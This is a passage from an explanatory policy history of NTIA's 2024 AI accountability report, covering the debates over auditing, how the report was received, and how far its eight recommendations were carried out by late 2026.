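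The dispute over timing was partly about cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology arm had estimated the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another commenter, the Certification Working Group, considered audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Goodman thought that shared standards and government help with compliance could lower the cost of audits.

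She also argued that requirements would help the field mature. Companies have little reason to buy audits that nobody demands, and few people will train as auditors if companies aren't buying. If government waits for enough auditors before it requires audits, it may wait a long time. Requiring some audits early, while paying for training and tools, is a reasonable solution. But NTIA did not say which systems should come first, when the requirements should begin or how an agency would know that the field was ready, so an agency could follow the recommendation and still require no audits for years.

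Goodman was similarly cautious about requiring developers to substantiate their claims before release. She called for "additional consideration" of whether to require this for some high-risk systems, in fields such as health care and finance. She thought the resulting delay could give accountability measures time to catch up with the technology.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Davidson wanted a system for auditing AI like the one for auditing company accounts. He said we can tell whether a company has the money it claims because there are widely accepted accounting practices and a system for accrediting auditors and holding them responsible.

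The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting standards for publicly traded companies in the United States, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, recognises those standards. A company's managers certify its accounts, and an independent auditor checks them. Another non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers and inspects the audit firms, sets standards for their work and can punish them. The SEC oversees this board too. Auditors can also be liable for false assurance, although Goodman mentioned this only in passing.

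In March 2024, AI had no agreed standards for auditing systems and no equivalent of the oversight board to inspect auditors. It also had no general legal duty to have systems audited, and no settled rule on the liability of auditors who wrongly approved them. A few organisations had started to certify AI auditors, and ISO was working on standards for the bodies that audit AI management.

Goodman drew several ideas from the comments, including an oversight board for AI auditors and a requirement that public companies assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor confirm the assessment. Neither is among the eight recommendations, which call more generally for guidelines, certification and coordination. Davidson praised a system with a strong regulator behind it, but his agency did not propose one for AI.

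The comparison with financial auditing also has limits. An auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but has no equivalent source to confirm that a hiring program is fair, because the answer depends on which measure of fairness the law adopts and on who applies for the job. The same program might satisfy the four-fifths rule at one hospital and fail it at another. Goodman recognised that what counts as problematic discrimination is a question of values, which the law and norms of each field have to answer.

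Davidson's comparison with financial auditing supports regulating AI auditors at least as strongly as it supports requiring AI audits. Public companies first had to have audits after the stock market crash of 1929, but Congress didn't create the board that oversees their auditors until 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other scandals had raised doubts about the auditors who approved the companies' accounts.

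Goodman also examined a less flattering parallel, the evaluation of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. ESG evaluators use many different standards, and she cited researchers who warned that the resulting certificates could become "cheap talk". When evaluators cannot measure an outcome, they often check whether the company followed a good process, and she suggested that AI auditors might do the same. This would make more systems auditable, but a hospital could follow every recommended procedure and still shortlist too few women. Goodman still found the ESG example somewhat encouraging, because evaluations had become more standardised as investors and others demanded clarity and governments required or rewarded better reporting.

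## How the report was received and what was acted on

Journalists covered the report mainly as a call for audits. Bloomberg Law (2024) headlined its article *Commerce Department Calls for Sweeping Audits of AI Models*. "Sweeping" describes the range of the recommendations, from research funding to liability, better than it describes the audits, which NTIA wanted only for high-risk systems and only "as needed". Axios reported more accurately that NTIA wanted audits of high-risk systems that directly affect rights and safety, though it too left out "as needed".

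Some news coverage misdescribed the report. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Releases Accountability Report, Calls for Independent Audits of AI* (2024) describes NTIA as a regulator and its recommendations as "new proposed rules", but the agency had proposed no rules and could not have enforced any. FedScoop's *NTIA calls for independent audits of AI systems in new accountability report* presents the eight recommendations as covering federal agencies' own use of AI, though most were about how agencies should hold private companies accountable.

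Davidson briefed reporters the day before the launch. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* reports that he thought that existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, could build audits into their work, and that not every recommendation needed a new law. Communications Daily's *NTIA's Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of 'High-Risk' AI Systems* quotes him as saying that a strong auditing system would take "years" but that "we have to get started soon". It also reports that he wanted to make technology companies liable for failing to honour their terms of service. NTIA's written recommendation on liability was less specific, asking only for further work on the rules.

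### Critics, lawyers and a quiet civil society

The Center for Data Innovation, which had urged regulators in 2023 to concentrate on deployers, criticized the report on the day it was published. In *NTIA's AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*, its policy manager, Hodan Omaar, called the report "a mixed bag". She welcomed the recommendations on guidance and support, which make up five of the eight, but objected to those on regulation. She wanted American businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers", and thought voluntary frameworks would adapt faster. When FedScoop asked NTIA to respond, the agency referred it to the press release and fact sheet.

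Omaar was right that audits take money and staff that a company could use for something else. But a hospital may decide not to buy a hiring program if it cannot tell whether the program works, and Davidson expected audits to increase confidence in AI and so help it spread. Neither offered evidence on which effect would be larger.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank with which Omaar's centre is affiliated, made a related point on a panel that Communications Daily covered. He said regulators were each proposing slightly different guardrails, and only companies above a certain size could afford the lawyers to follow them all. This is a good argument against uncoordinated rules but a weaker one against the report, since NTIA wanted a central body partly to coordinate the regulators of different sectors.

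The Federalist Society's *Some Thoughts on NTIA's New Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* was harsher, predicting "a mountain of paperwork wrapped in miles of red tape". It complained that NTIA had not clearly defined AI, weighed costs against benefits or cited direct statutory authority for its plan. The objection about costs is the most damaging, because NTIA asserted that the costs of mandatory audits "can be managed" but did not estimate the total or compare it with the harm that audits might prevent.

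The objection about authority is weaker, because NTIA had acknowledged that some agencies would need new powers. The author suspected, however, that NTIA's real purpose was to encourage agencies to stretch their existing powers, and expected the Supreme Court to make this harder. In June 2024 the Court did so by ending *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. After that, an agency relying on an old statute to require AI audits would have had a weaker legal position.

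Law firms told their clients to treat the report as a forecast. Wiley Rein wrote in *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* that it had no immediate or direct effect on the private sector but gave agencies "a roadmap". In *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*, Hogan Lovells predicted, largely correctly, that federal policy in 2024 would continue to come from agencies acting under Executive Order 14110 unless Congress stepped in.

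The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, highlighted NTIA's wish to bring civil society into standards work and make the published standards easier to obtain (*NTIA Publishes AI Accountability Policy Report*, 2024). At the Yale launch, OpenAI's head of policy planning, David Robinson, compared the most widely used AI models with nuclear reactors and household appliances, both of which need regulatory frameworks. He wanted to start with disclosure standards.

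Responses from civil society are hard to find, although advocacy groups had written at length in 2023. This may be partly because comments on NTIA's separate inquiry into open models closed on the day it published the accountability report. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and other rights groups sent their *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) to that inquiry the same day. Meta and Google also spoke to Axios about open models.

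Congress had its own bills under way. Roll Call pointed to two proposals from 2023, the Blumenthal and Hawley plan for a licensing agency that could conduct audits and a bill from Senators Thune and Klobuchar for an advisory body on AI standards. Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute in April 2024 that many of her recommendations were "now percolating in Congress", but that she could not claim to have caused this.

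### What became of the eight recommendations

By December 2026 the government had not fully carried out any of the report's eight recommendations. Much of what it did do began with Executive Order 14110, older laws or later orders by President Trump.

| Recommendation | Status in December 2026 | Main origin of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audits and auditors | Partly carried out: guidance on testing, but no federal certification of auditors | Executive Order 14110 |
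| 2. Disclosure and access | Partly carried out: for AI that the government buys | Executive Order 14110, then Trump's Executive Order 14319 |
| 3. Liability | Not done; senators proposed a bill instead | Congress |
| 4. People and tools | Partly carried out: a testing institute and a pilot research resource | Executive Order 14110 and related work |
| 5. Research | Partly carried out: through the same bodies | Programmes that predate the report |
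| 6. Independent evaluations | Not done for private companies; agencies review their own AI | Laws of 2020 and 2022, Executive Order 14110 |
| 7. Cross-sector capacity | Partly carried out: coordination among agencies, but no national registries | The same laws and order |
| 8. Contracting | Partly carried out, then revised under Trump | The same laws and order, then Trump's orders |

#### Contracts and the government's own AI

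The government did the most on contracting. On 28 March 2024, the day after NTIA published its report, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute that the memorandum aligned with her recommendation, but it did not come from her report. OMB explained in its response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that it had published a draft on 1 November 2023 and was acting under Executive Order 14110 and two statutes. Goodman had cited that draft in her report as a significant step.

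The memorandum applied to AI that could affect people's rights or safety. If the hospital that ranks nurses belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, it would have had to assess the program's likely effects and test it in realistic conditions by 1 December 2024. Someone not directly involved in developing the program would then have had to review the results. If the hospital could not reduce the risks to an acceptable level, it would have had to stop using the program. These requirements did not apply to private hospitals.

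However, the reviewer could work for the same agency, which made the evaluation less independent than the outside evaluation Goodman wanted for high-risk systems. For AI purchases, OMB only recommended that agencies obtain model, data and system cards and check contractors' claims themselves.

Some commenters had asked OMB to make approval of an agency's budget depend on its compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance. An agency's main penalty for breaking the rules was therefore losing use of the AI system, and its own chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would seriously impede the agency's work.

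OMB added a memorandum on buying AI later in 2024. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), the revocation left open what would happen to the actions agencies had taken under the order. On 3 April OMB replaced both memoranda, as Wiley Rein reported in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025).

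The replacements kept much of the structure. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system must still review the assessment. The definition of "high-impact" covers AI that is a principal basis for decisions about access to employment, so it could include the program at the Veterans Affairs hospital.

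In 2024 OMB told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them choose a human alternative. The 2025 memorandum leaves both duties out of its minimum practices and exempts small pilot programmes. This matters for the accountability chain because a rejected nurse who does not know that software ranked her is unlikely to appeal.

#### Disclosure, now for a different purpose

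The Trump administration went further than its predecessor in one respect, by making it compulsory to ask vendors for documentation. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". To carry it out, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, requires agencies buying a large language model to request:

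- the policy on acceptable uses
- model, system or data cards
- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles

Those principles are "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", while Goodman's main concerns were safety, fairness and whether systems worked as claimed. The documents overlap, but an agency checking a model for political bias may not look at how it treats disabled job applicants.

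The memorandum also attaches a consequence to disclosure, which Goodman thought earlier transparency efforts lacked. OMB told agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they could terminate the contract if a vendor broke the principles and refused to correct the problem. The rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

How much this achieves depends on whether agencies use it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards and did not ask for the sources of training data. A vendor could therefore give the kind of vague description that Goodman criticised in Meta's documentation for Llama 2. Vendors can also supply their own test results. Hickok pointed out that OMB's procurement guidance of April 2025 required independent evaluation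 for AI purchases, but the new memorandum does not require it for language models.

She especially criticised the leniency towards existing contracts, which agencies need to change only "to the extent practicable". Her main example was xAI's model Grok. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and other groups had told OMB that Grok's output was neither objective nor neutral, citing conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. Hickok wrote that the government was nevertheless expanding its use of Grok by March 2026. She was a party to the dispute, but the case illustrates that a contractual penalty has little effect if the customer will not apply it.

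Some departments have put the rules into their purchasing procedures. On 8 May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* gave contracting officers mandatory steps for doing so. But the memorandum covers AI that the government buys, not AI that grant recipients use, although NTIA had wanted sound practices from grantees as well. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

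#### Audits and independent evaluation

In July 2024, under Executive Order 14110, NIST published a generative AI companion to its risk framework, with suggestions on testing before release and disclosing incidents. This guidance helps developers and evaluators decide what to examine, but it does not establish who is qualified to be an auditor.

The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in the same month, came closer to NTIA's first recommendation. The bill would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks on AI systems, and an advisory committee propose criteria for certifying the people who carry out those checks. The resemblance does not show that the senators took the idea from NTIA. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2025.

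Federal law still has no general requirement that private companies have high-risk AI independently evaluated. Goodman had expected requirements to create demand for auditors, but the federal government has created little of it, and agencies' internal reviews do not need outside auditors.

#### Registries and incident reports

None of the three national registries that NTIA suggested exists. The nearest equivalent to its registry of high-risk uses is the inventories in which agencies list their own AI. These date back to an executive order from Trump's first term. Hickok counted 2,133 uses at the start of 2025, not including military and intelligence ones. The administration then removed the information from its AI website. OMB kept the annual publication requirement in April 2025, but the government missed a deadline that November, and the combined inventory was still incomplete in March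 2026.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended reporting and common standards for AI incidents. The purchasing rules of December 2025 also require a channel for complaints about language models, but Hickok noted that the complaints usually go to the vendor. Complaints held privately by vendors do not replace the national database that Goodman wanted.

#### The institute and the research resource

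After the report came out, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given NIST's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, endorsed it, so industry did not oppose all federal work on testing. But Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre works with companies on voluntary testing and concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. The centre preserves some of the government expertise that NTIA wanted, but its focus is narrower than Goodman's, which included discrimination and other harms that depend on how a system is used.

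Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute in April 2024 that a new bill would fund datasets and computing power, which auditors and researchers could use to test models without depending on AI companies. NTIA had wanted Congress to establish the National AI Research Resource in law, but Congress had not done so by January 2025. The Trump administration later supported the resource in its AI Action Plan.

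#### Liability

The federal government does not appear to have held the meeting of legal experts and affected communities that NTIA recommended. The main activity on liability came from Congress, where Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over harm from defective ones. Durbin had already asked for civil liability in his 2023 letter to NTIA, before Goodman wrote her report.

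A product-liability law would settle some questions that Goodman left open, such as when a developer must pay for a defect. Until Congress passes one, courts must decide them under existing law, without the federal advice that NTIA recommended.

### NTIA after Davidson

Davidson left NTIA in January 2025, and under new leadership the agency was given a very different task in AI policy. On 11 December 2025, the day OMB issued its rules on "unbiased" models, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. He told the Commerce Department to have NTIA's head set conditions on money left in the federal broadband programme, so that states with such laws could lose access to some of it.

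In 2024, NTIA used its advisory role to argue for more accountability requirements. The 2025 order gave the agency a role in discouraging states from adopting some of them. Davidson's report did not propose withholding broadband money over state AI laws.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

By December 2026, members of Congress had returned to several of the report's issues, with much more powerful AI systems in mind. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

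The power to block models goes beyond NTIA's call for agencies to require evaluations "as needed". But the new proposals are for frontier AI, the most capable models. A law aimed at those models would probably not cover a program that ranks job applicants, which NTIA could have considered high-risk.

The three proposals differ on how much a developer must do before release. Schiff's bill would require government approval for advanced models, which is closer to the licences that OpenAI proposed in 2023 than to NTIA's certification "in some circumstances". Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies. NTIA had recommended regulatory inspections and independent evaluations, but not a permanent government presence.

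Goodman had left liability for further study, but the SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.
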